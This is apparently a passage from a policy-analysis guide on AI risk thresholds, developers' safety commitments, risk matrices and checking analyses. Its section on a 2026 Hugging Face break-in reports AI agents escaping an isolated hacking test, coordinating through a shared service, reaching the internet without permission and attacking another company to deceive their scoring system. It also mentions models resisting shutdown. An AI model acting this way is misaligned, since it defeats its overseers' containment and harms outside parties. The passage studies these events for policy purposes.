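A trigger needs an indicator, a threshold, an owner, a response and a deadline. In the table, the analyst sets out these five parts for a capability that is still some way off, attacking hospitals whose staff actively defend their networks. All the details are invented.

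| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What someone will measure | The longest attack on a defended test network that any open-weight model completes, in hours of expert work |
| Threshold | The reading that sets off the response | 4.2 hours, compared with 2.5 hours today |
| Owner | Who takes the reading and declares the result | A named official at the government's AI testing body |
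| Response | What the government will do | Pay for security staff to monitor every hospital's network at night |
| Deadline | When it has to be done | Contracts signed within one month, every hospital covered within nine |

The threshold looks surprisingly low, given that the analyst thinks the real danger begins at 20 hours, or eight times today's level. It has to be low because the capability keeps growing while the government responds. If the capability doubles every four months, it reaches eight times today's level after three doublings, or 12 months. The response takes nine months, so it has to start in month 3. By then the capability will have grown by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7. In general:

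Threshold = M / 2^(R/D)

Here M is the dangerous level as a multiple of today's, R is the response time and D is the doubling time. A threshold of four times today's level is only half the dangerous level, but it would trigger the response in month 8, five months too late.

Small changes in the assumptions move the threshold a long way.

| Assumption | Threshold, as a multiple of today's level |
|---|---|
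| Original example | 1.7 |
| The capability doubles every 8 months | 3.7 |
| The capability doubles every 3 months | 1.0 |
| Testers measure it only once every 3 months | 1.0 |
| The response takes 15 months | 0.6 |
| Advance preparation cuts the response to 3 months | 4.8 |

A threshold of 1 or below means the government should start now. Infrequent testing lowers the threshold because the capability might cross the line just after a test, and nobody would know until the next one three months later. Advance preparation raises it, because if the ministry chooses suppliers and drafts contracts now, it can wait six months longer before committing most of the money and use that time to collect evidence.

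The formula assumes smooth growth. The record jumps in cyber capability by the two closed models in April 2026 suggest that a model might go from below the threshold to beyond the danger level in a single release. The owner should therefore test each important new model when it comes out, as well as on fixed dates.

Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reassessing a policy, such as AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks. But they are sceptical of "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional examinations and outgrown tests meant to last for years, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute what it means when a model reaches one, and the right response may depend on circumstances nobody foresaw.

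These are good reasons to let the owner explain publicly why a response no longer fits. But governments had not attached a response to those milestones, so their inaction is weak evidence about triggers that come with a planned response. AI developers have made commitments to respond to specific triggers, so their record is more informative.

### How developers' advance commitments have fared

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards once a model reached a certain level of capability, and Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not introduce them in time. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic was the first developer with such a framework and that 11 others followed. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a stricter set of safeguards, mainly against people seeking help with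 chemical and biological weapons. When it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the relevant safeguards as a precaution.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and gave three reasons. First, the thresholds were far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed the quick biology tests, so it could not claim that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had been slow to act. Third, no company could meet the strictest requirements alone, since protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible", according to RAND. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

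The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company also promises a public list of non-binding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models.

thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe the company broke its word, and that some conclude no developer's safety commitments are worth anything. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had said it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments, but concedes that people could easily think the promise was binding.

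Williams and Freund traced the exception through earlier versions of Anthropic's policy. At first Anthropic could loosen its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", but the second version let it do so if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and that other companies will weaken their own policies. They still prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept. They also welcome the risk reports, although Anthropic largely judges its own progress.

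Any government that designs a trigger should avoid a problem in Anthropic's old policy. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold could mean very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Anthropic also wrote the trigger, judged whether a model had reached it, paid for the response and could change the rules. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists six versions in less than three years. Version 3.0 also removed references to cyber operations, which earlier versions had covered only as a capability to watch, so the analyst cannot rely on the policy for warning of attacks on hospitals.

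OpenAI's commitment led to faster action. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared on 7 August, the day after the company concluded that it could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber capability in its Astra model. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's actions during training and testing. Acting when a capability cannot be ruled out is a sensible threshold when tests are ambiguous, because doubt then leads to precautions instead of delay.

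Further tests took until 1 September. Astra got a perfect score on a published benchmark, but the testers suspected it had seen the material in training, so they built a new test from recently disclosed flaws. They also asked experts to assess the model. OpenAI then confirmed the critical rating, and the restricted release followed two days later. The rating changed the conditions of the release but did not prevent it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

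OpenAI's justification was that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough, and that defenders should be able to find flaws before attackers do. When OpenAI tested attempts to bypass the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve requests still got past the model's own refusals, though OpenAI also uses other filters and monitoring.

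The obvious objection is in the headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, which continues that the company "releases it anyway". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the opposite complaint, that the safeguards may stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that defines the critical level. The company used the same definition for its first warning on 7 August and its final rating on 1 September, but it still decided for itself whether its safeguards were good enough.

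Two companies are too few to establish a pattern. In these cases, companies kept their commitments when the response took weeks and left them with a product to sell, while Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had been tested. A government can improve on both by assigning the measurement to someone who would not bear the burden of the response, and by choosing a response it can realistically carry out.

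### The advice on hospitals

The analyst can deal with the disagreement between the panel's estimate of 12% and her own of 24% by dividing the backup programme in two. The whole programme costs $4.5 million and saves $30 million if an attack disables a hospital that year. Suppose $1 million would pay for the weakest hospitals to test their existing backups and practise working on paper, and that this would save $15 million if such an attack happened. This part is worth doing if the chance of an attack is above about 7%, and both estimates are. The remaining $3.5 million would save another $15 million, so it is worth spending only if the chance is above about 23%. Her estimate is just above that threshold, and the panel's is well below it.

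She therefore gives ministers three recommendations:

1. Act now on the first $1 million and issue the guidance to hospitals, which may already be too late if it takes three months. Require hospitals to report attempted attacks to a shared log, and start drafting the rule on how quickly they must restore essential services. If AI adds nothing to the threat, the chance of a successful attack is about 6% a year, and the first $1 million wastes very little.
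2. Prepare the remaining backups and the night-time monitoring, but commit the money only when a trigger fires.
3. Wait before passing any permanent law against cyber functions in AI models. Such a law would be hard to repeal, would hinder defenders, and would come too late to stop the capability from spreading.

The test of open-weight models can trigger the monitoring. For the backups, she proposes counting attempted attacks in ten similar regions. The expected total is three a year at the old rate of 0.3 attempts per region, and nine at the higher rate of 0.9. If ministers release the money at the sixth attempt within a year, they have about an 8% chance of acting on a false alarm at the old rate and a 12% chance of missing an increase to the higher one. These figures assume that attempts are independent and consistently reported, so one gang attacking six hospitals in a week would need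 a separate judgement.

Some evidence would change her advice before the year ends. If the shared supplier confirms a break-in, which one member of her panel may already know about, the chance of an attack is probably well above 23%, and ministers should fund the whole programme at once. If the weakest hospitals show that they recently restored their systems within hours, the first $1 million would save much less than $15 million. If it would save less than about $8 million, the panel's 12% chance of an attack would no longer justify spending it.

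A year with few attempts would also be evidence, provided open-weight models could carry out complete attacks throughout that year. If the ten regions recorded three or fewer attempts, she would advise ministers to cancel the second stage of the backup programme, because there would be only a 2% chance of so few at the higher rate.

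## Checking the analysis and keeping it up to date

The analyst's advice on hospitals is based on short rules, the opinions of five experts and a few past attacks. Ministers need a way to check whether it is wrong, and they may reasonably ask why they should trust such simple rules.

### When simple rules can be trusted

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that a simple rule can predict better than a complex model that uses more information. His explanation starts from two kinds of error. A rule that ignores something important will be wrong in a consistent direction, which statisticians call bias. A model with many adjustable parts has less bias, but it also fits the accidents of the data it learned from, so a slightly different sample would have led to a different prediction. Statisticians call this variance. On average:

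Squared error = bias² + variance + random noise

More data reduces a model's variance but not its bias. A complex model therefore needs plenty of data to beat a simple rule, and the conditions that produced the data must still hold.

An invented example shows how much data that can take. Ten regions average 0.3 attempted attacks on hospitals a year, and each region's true rate is 0.1 above or below that average. An analyst can estimate one region's rate from its own record or from the average of all ten. After three years, the estimate from the region's own record is unbiased but has a variance of about 0.1. The ten-region average has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.01, so its expected squared error is only a fifth as large, even though it ignores everything particular to the region. The region's own record becomes more accurate only after 27 years, and AI will probably have changed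 the rate long before then.

Investors face the same problem. Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared splitting money equally among assets with formulas that calculate the best mix from past returns. They estimated that, for 25 assets, the standard formula would need about 250 years of monthly data to do better than an equal split.

Haldane and Madouros (2012), two Bank of England officials, applied this reasoning to bank regulation. They compared the regulator's task to catching a frisbee. Calculating its flight path would take a physicist, but dogs and people can catch it by running so that it stays at about the same angle in their view.

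Their simple measure for banks was the leverage ratio, which is a bank's capital divided by its total assets. International rules relied mainly on a more complex ratio, in which safer assets counted for less and large banks could often use their own models to set the weights. Suppose two banks each have $200 billion of assets. The first has $4 billion of capital and assets with an average weight of 20%, so its risk-weighted ratio is 4/40, or 10%. The second has $10 billion of capital and assets with an average weight of 60%, so its ratio is 10/120, or about 8%. The first bank looks safer on this measure, but its leverage ratio is only 2%, compared with 5% for the second. A 2% fall in the value of its assets would wipe out its capital, and if the weights are wrong, such a fall may be more likely than the risk-weighted ratio suggests.

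Haldane and Madouros tested how well measures like these would have predicted the financial crisis, in one case using about a hundred large banks. According to the Bank of England's *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), a summary of their paper, the leverage ratio and measures based on market prices predicted better than risk-weighted ratios and models with many indicators. The two officials also argued that complex rules are expensive to apply and encourage banks to arrange their business to suit the rules.

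Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014), in *Taking Uncertainty Seriously*, studied "fast-and-frugal" decision trees, which ask a few questions in a fixed order and can stop after any of them. A tree for banks might look like this, with invented cut-offs:

1. Is capital less than 4% of total assets? If so, raise a warning. If not, go on.
2. Do market prices suggest that the bank is short of capital? If not, stop without a warning. If so, go on.
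3. Does the bank borrow more than $200 billion from other financial firms? If so, raise a warning. If not, stop without one.

A bank that fails the first question cannot make up for it with good answers to the others. In a regression, the standard statistical alternative, every indicator contributes to the score, so strength on one can hide weakness on another. Aikman and colleagues found that such trees can predict bank failures about as well as regressions that need more information. Gigerenzer co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent test of his ideas. A tree that predicts no better than a regression is still useful, because a minister can follow it and dispute each step.

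These results may not carry over to AI. Researchers knew which banks had failed, so they could choose good indicators and score the predictions. With few past cases, a useless indicator can match them all by luck. Suppose an analyst has five past cases and twenty yes-or-no indicators that are no better than coin tosses. Each has a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five outcomes, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (31/32)^20, or about 47%. With a hundred cases, a perfect match by luck would be practically impossible. Even the bank tests draw heavily on a single crisis, and the next crisis may have different causes.

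The leverage ratio is convincing partly because capital absorbs losses whatever caused them. The time a hospital needs to restore its services is a similar indicator, because it affects the damage whether the cause is a criminal attack, a software fault or a flood. An analyst can trust simple rules like these more than a rule that predicts which AI model will be dangerous, because she has hardly any past cases on which to base that prediction.

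### When colours rank risks the wrong way round

Many governments summarise risks in a matrix, with likelihood on one side, damage on the other and a colour in each cell. It is simple in a less helpful way, because it discards information the analyst already has. Louis Anthony Cox, whose criticism of multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence came up earlier, examined these matrices in a separate 2008 article, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*

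Suppose a likelihood below 10% counts as low and one between 10% and 50% as medium, and that damage between $10 million and $100 million counts as medium. A risk with two medium ratings is yellow, and one with a low and a medium rating is green.

| Risk | Likelihood in a year | Damage | Colour | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% (medium) | $11 million (medium) | Yellow | $1.2 million |
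| B | 9% (low) | $90 million (medium) | Green | $8.1 million |

Ministers who ranked the risks by colour would deal with A first, although the expected loss from B is nearly seven times as high. This happens because the categories are wide. Damage of $11 million gets the same rating as damage of $90 million, while likelihoods of 9% and 11% get different ratings.

Cox found that a matrix can do worse than chance when frequent harms tend to be small and rare ones large, as is common with cyberattacks. In one of his examples, converted into dollars, likelihood is rated high above 50% and damage is rated high above $50 million. A risk is green if both ratings are low and yellow if one is high. Suppose that for every risk, the likelihood in per cent and the damage in millions of dollars add up to 75. A risk with a likelihood of 37.5% and damage of $37.5 million is green, with an expected loss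 of $14.1 million. A 10% chance of losing $65 million is yellow, but its expected loss is only $6.5 million. Every green risk in this example has a larger expected loss than every yellow one, so setting priorities at random would work better than using the matrix.

Cox also calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. He wanted analysts to use matrices cautiously and explain the judgements behind them. If ministers insist on colours, the analyst can calculate the expected loss first and use the result to choose the colour. She should show how close each risk is to a boundary between colours. Her panel's estimate of 12% and her own of 24% would fall into different categories if the boundary were at 20%.

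### Four checks

The analyst can run four checks on her own work, or ask a colleague to run them:

1. A second team rates the same case without seeing the first team's answers.
2. She varies each input to see whether the advice changes.
3. She applies the framework to an event that has already happened.
4. She sets a date on which the analysis expires.

For the first check, the teams need the same documents and a fair way to count agreement. Suppose each team sorts 20 hospitals into urgent and not urgent, each calls four urgent, and they agree on 16 of the 20. An agreement rate of 80% sounds good, but two teams that each picked four hospitals at random would agree on 68% on average. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, subtracts this chance agreement:

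(80 − 68) / (100 − 68) = 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here the teams agree on only two of the six hospitals that either team called urgent. The analyst should look at the other four, where she will probably find which question the teams understood differently. Two teams from the same ministry may also agree because they share a mistaken assumption.

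She can do the second check in an hour. With the panel's figure of 12%, the first stage of the backup programme has an average net benefit of 0.12 × $15 million − $1 million = $0.8 million. The table shows how the net benefit changes when she varies one figure at a time within an invented range.

| Input | Range | Net benefit | Does the advice change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack | 10% to 24% | $0.5 million to $2.6 million | No |
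| Saving if it happens | $6 million to $20 million | −$0.3 million to $1.4 million | Yes |
| Cost | $0.8 million to $1.5 million | $1 million to $0.3 million | No |

She should therefore spend any remaining time on the estimate of the saving, for instance by asking hospitals how long their last restoration took, which would be more useful than another round of forecasting. But changing one input at a time can miss a combination that changes the advice. If the chance is 10% and the cost is $1.5 million, the net benefit is zero, although neither change alone would have altered the advice.

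### Testing a framework on the Hugging Face break-in

The third check needs a framework published before the event. *Converging Risks*, which the Federation of American Scientists published in May 2026, discussed whether an AI system could itself be a threat. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The Federation of American Scientists described a theory that AI systems with very different goals may take similar harmful intermediate steps, because those steps help with almost any goal. It cited "early, limited evidence" from controlled demonstrations in which some models interfered with their own evaluation or resisted being shut down. It also reported the objection that many demonstrations used artificial settings that may have encouraged such behaviour. The Federation also warned that several AI systems could interact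 in ways that nobody had coordinated or could fully see, with dangerous results even if each system seemed to work properly alone.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing its models' hacking abilities with weaker safeguards than those on its public products. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service, reached the internet without permission and broke into other companies' systems. Many of their tasks may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

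In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. These agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed the scoring system would also check their method. They seem to have attacked mostly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in.

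Wijk and his colleagues, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their counts are good evidence of the incident's scale, but their account of the agents' motives is less certain.

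| Question | What a reader of *Converging Risks* could have expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the actor? | Possibly an AI system, though the evidence was limited and disputed | AI agents, without a human directing the attack |
| What might they do? | Interfere with their own evaluation | They tried to deceive the scoring system |
| Could several systems make it worse? | Yes, by interacting in ways nobody had planned | About 1,200 agents shared information and divided up the work |
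| When, where and how large? | No estimate | July 2026, starting from a developer's own tests |

The framework covered the kind of danger well but did not indicate its timing or size. A reader in May could reasonably have considered an attack by AI agents possible but ranked it well below attacks by criminals. Nothing in the section on AI as a threat suggested that the first large case might start inside a safety test. This omission matters because the Federation of American Scientists recommends more testing, and the incident shows that testers have to contain a model as well as measure it.

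The written discussion was more useful than the formula. The agents apparently had no wish to harm Hugging Face, so an analyst who entered zero for intent, which is part of the threat, would have calculated a risk of zero. It would be better to ask what an agent is trying to achieve and whether breaking a rule would help it. That question covers the July incident without assuming that AI systems are hostile.

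OpenAI had evidence of the danger weeks before the break-in. An agent left the first unauthorised message on 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access later that month. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant these findings were, and the tests resumed after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Analysts outside OpenAI could not have seen them, which is a good argument for requiring developers to report near misses as well as completed attacks.

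A single success is weak evidence for a framework, because a document that warns of as many dangers as *Converging Risks* is likely to match some later event. A fairer test would have someone else choose several events and also count the warnings that did not come true. The reader would have to write down what the framework predicts before learning the details, since almost any text looks prophetic to someone who knows the outcome.

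The analyst still has a reason to change her own work, because her estimate of attacks on hospitals counts only attempts by criminals. She adds a line for AI agents that go beyond their instructions, marks the number as unknown, and asks whether the backups would also help in that case. They would, so her advice stays the same.

### Expiry dates and outdated thresholds

A trigger sets off a response only if somebody measures a change, so an analysis also needs expiry dates, which prompt a review even if nobody has measured anything. The parts of an analysis go out of date at different speeds, so they need different dates. The estimate of how many months are left before open-weight models catch up might expire after three months or when an important new model comes out, whichever is sooner. The estimate of the damage from a hospital shutdown could last two years. When an estimate expires,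 ministers should stop relying on it until somebody has checked it. They should not automatically cancel the backups it helped to justify, because hospitals would then lose their protection whenever an official was late with a review.

Laws that apply only above a fixed amount of training compute show why a number needs such a date. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 calculations, just below the threshold.

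When the EU agreed on that figure in 2023, training compute was a fair guide to what a model could do. It is a weaker guide now that models can do more by using extra compute when they answer, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted. Producing a token takes about 2 × N calculations, so a model that uses 100,000 tokens on a problem instead of 1,000 uses a hundred times as much compute, and may solve a problem it would otherwise have failed. Its training still took 9 × 10^24 calculations, so it stays below the threshold.

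More efficient training makes the problem worse. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, as costs do in the earlier example, a capability that takes 3 × 10^25 calculations today will take about 3 × 10^24 in two years, well below the threshold.

Training compute still has advantages as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and an inspector can check the figure against records of chip use, whereas tests of a finished model come later and their results can be disputed. The AI Act also lets the European Commission change the threshold and classify a model below it as a systemic risk, which makes the threshold less rigid, provided the Commission reviews it. A government writing a new law could require a yearly review and also cover any model that tests show to have dangerous capabilities.

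### Unstated assumptions about existential risk

An analysis can pass all four checks and still depend on unstated assumptions. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) find this problem in research on existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024, found 188 different publications, and kept the 81 peer-reviewed papers that fit their review. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

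Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims with little support in the papers they reviewed. Some papers define dangerous AI by consciousness or self-awareness, although nobody has shown that a machine can have either. Others treat intelligence as a contest between humans and machines, or calculate tipping points from speculative growth models. Few discuss who owns the infrastructure, what large technology companies want, or how people and governments might respond. Bareis and colleagues also borrow a criticism of "if and then" reasoning, in which a writer begins with "if AI becomes uncontrollable" and soon treats the "if" as a fact.

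Suppose a catastrophe requires four conditions, each with a 50% chance once the earlier ones hold. Its probability is 0.5^4, or about 6%. A reader who takes the first two conditions for granted will overestimate it as 25%.

Bareis and colleagues also argue that speculation about catastrophe harms efforts to regulate the damage AI does now. They want researchers to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how companies and institutions build AI into society, because any future catastrophe would depend on those arrangements.

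The best reply to the review is that the case for taking loss of control seriously does not depend on the weak assumptions it found. The case depends on AI systems that pursue goals, can get round restrictions, and escape effective supervision. The agents in July met all three conditions for several days, whether or not they were conscious. The review could not have included this evidence, and because it covered only peer-reviewed papers, it also left out much of the technical work that AI companies and independent researchers publish themselves. Its criticism therefore applies more strongly to the papers it covered than to the risk itself. The July incident is still a long way from human extinction, and anyone who argues from one to the other has to defend every step between them.

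There is also evidence against the claim about distraction. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. But the experiments measured public concern. A parliament has limited time for debate, so one subject may still displace another there.

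Bareis and colleagues make a good point about structure, and the incident supports it. The incident depended on weaker safeguards, a shared service and poor communication between teams at OpenAI, as well as on what the agents could do. An analyst who followed Bareis and colleagues' advice would have asked about the first three. She can apply that advice to any warning, including those about present harms, by listing the conditions the warning depends on and noting which have evidence behind them.

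### Using AI to compare policy proposals

Checking an analysis takes time, and governments publish more AI proposals than an analyst can read. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses AI to score how strongly a proposal emphasises five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. A legislator can use the scores to see quickly whether a bill is mainly about export controls or consumer protection, and to compare it with many others. The scores do not measure whether a proposal would work or is desirable.

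Carvão and colleagues combined expert views with an analysis of policy texts to write a scoring guide for each goal. They used from 10 documents (for antitrust) to 28 (for industrial policy) per goal, then tried the method on a larger collection. They also compared commercial language models with their own model, which they had adapted to the scoring guides, and concluded that the commercial ones understate differences between proposals. Their own model was the benchmark, so the comparison shows that the models disagree but not which is right.

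One of their techniques, cosine similarity, measures how similar two texts are in the words they use. It equals 1 when the words occur in the same proportions and 0 when the texts have no words in common. Using a simple word count, the phrase "report incidents" scores 0.71 against the invented rule "developers must report incidents" and 0.63 against another, "developers need not report incidents". The scores are close even though the rules have opposite effects. Language models usually handle the word "not" correctly, but Carvão and colleagues warn that scores from commercial models vary with the model and the wording of the request.

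A more serious error would be to assume that a proposal will do more about a risk because it emphasises that risk more. A bill can mention safety on every page without giving anyone the power to enforce it, while a one-page law that makes developers pay for damage may do more. Officials who know how the tool works could also add phrases that raise a proposal's score, much as banks adapt to complex rules. If two teams use the same model to rate the same proposals, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

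The tool is best suited to sorting. The analyst could use it to pick out from 600 proposals the 30 that seem to concern attacks on public services, and then read those herself. She would also need to read a random sample of the 570 it rejected, because she would otherwise never see the proposals it missed. If she samples 30 and finds that the tool was right to reject all of them, she can be about 95% confident that it wrongly rejected no more than a tenth of the 570, which could still mean more than 50 missed proposals.
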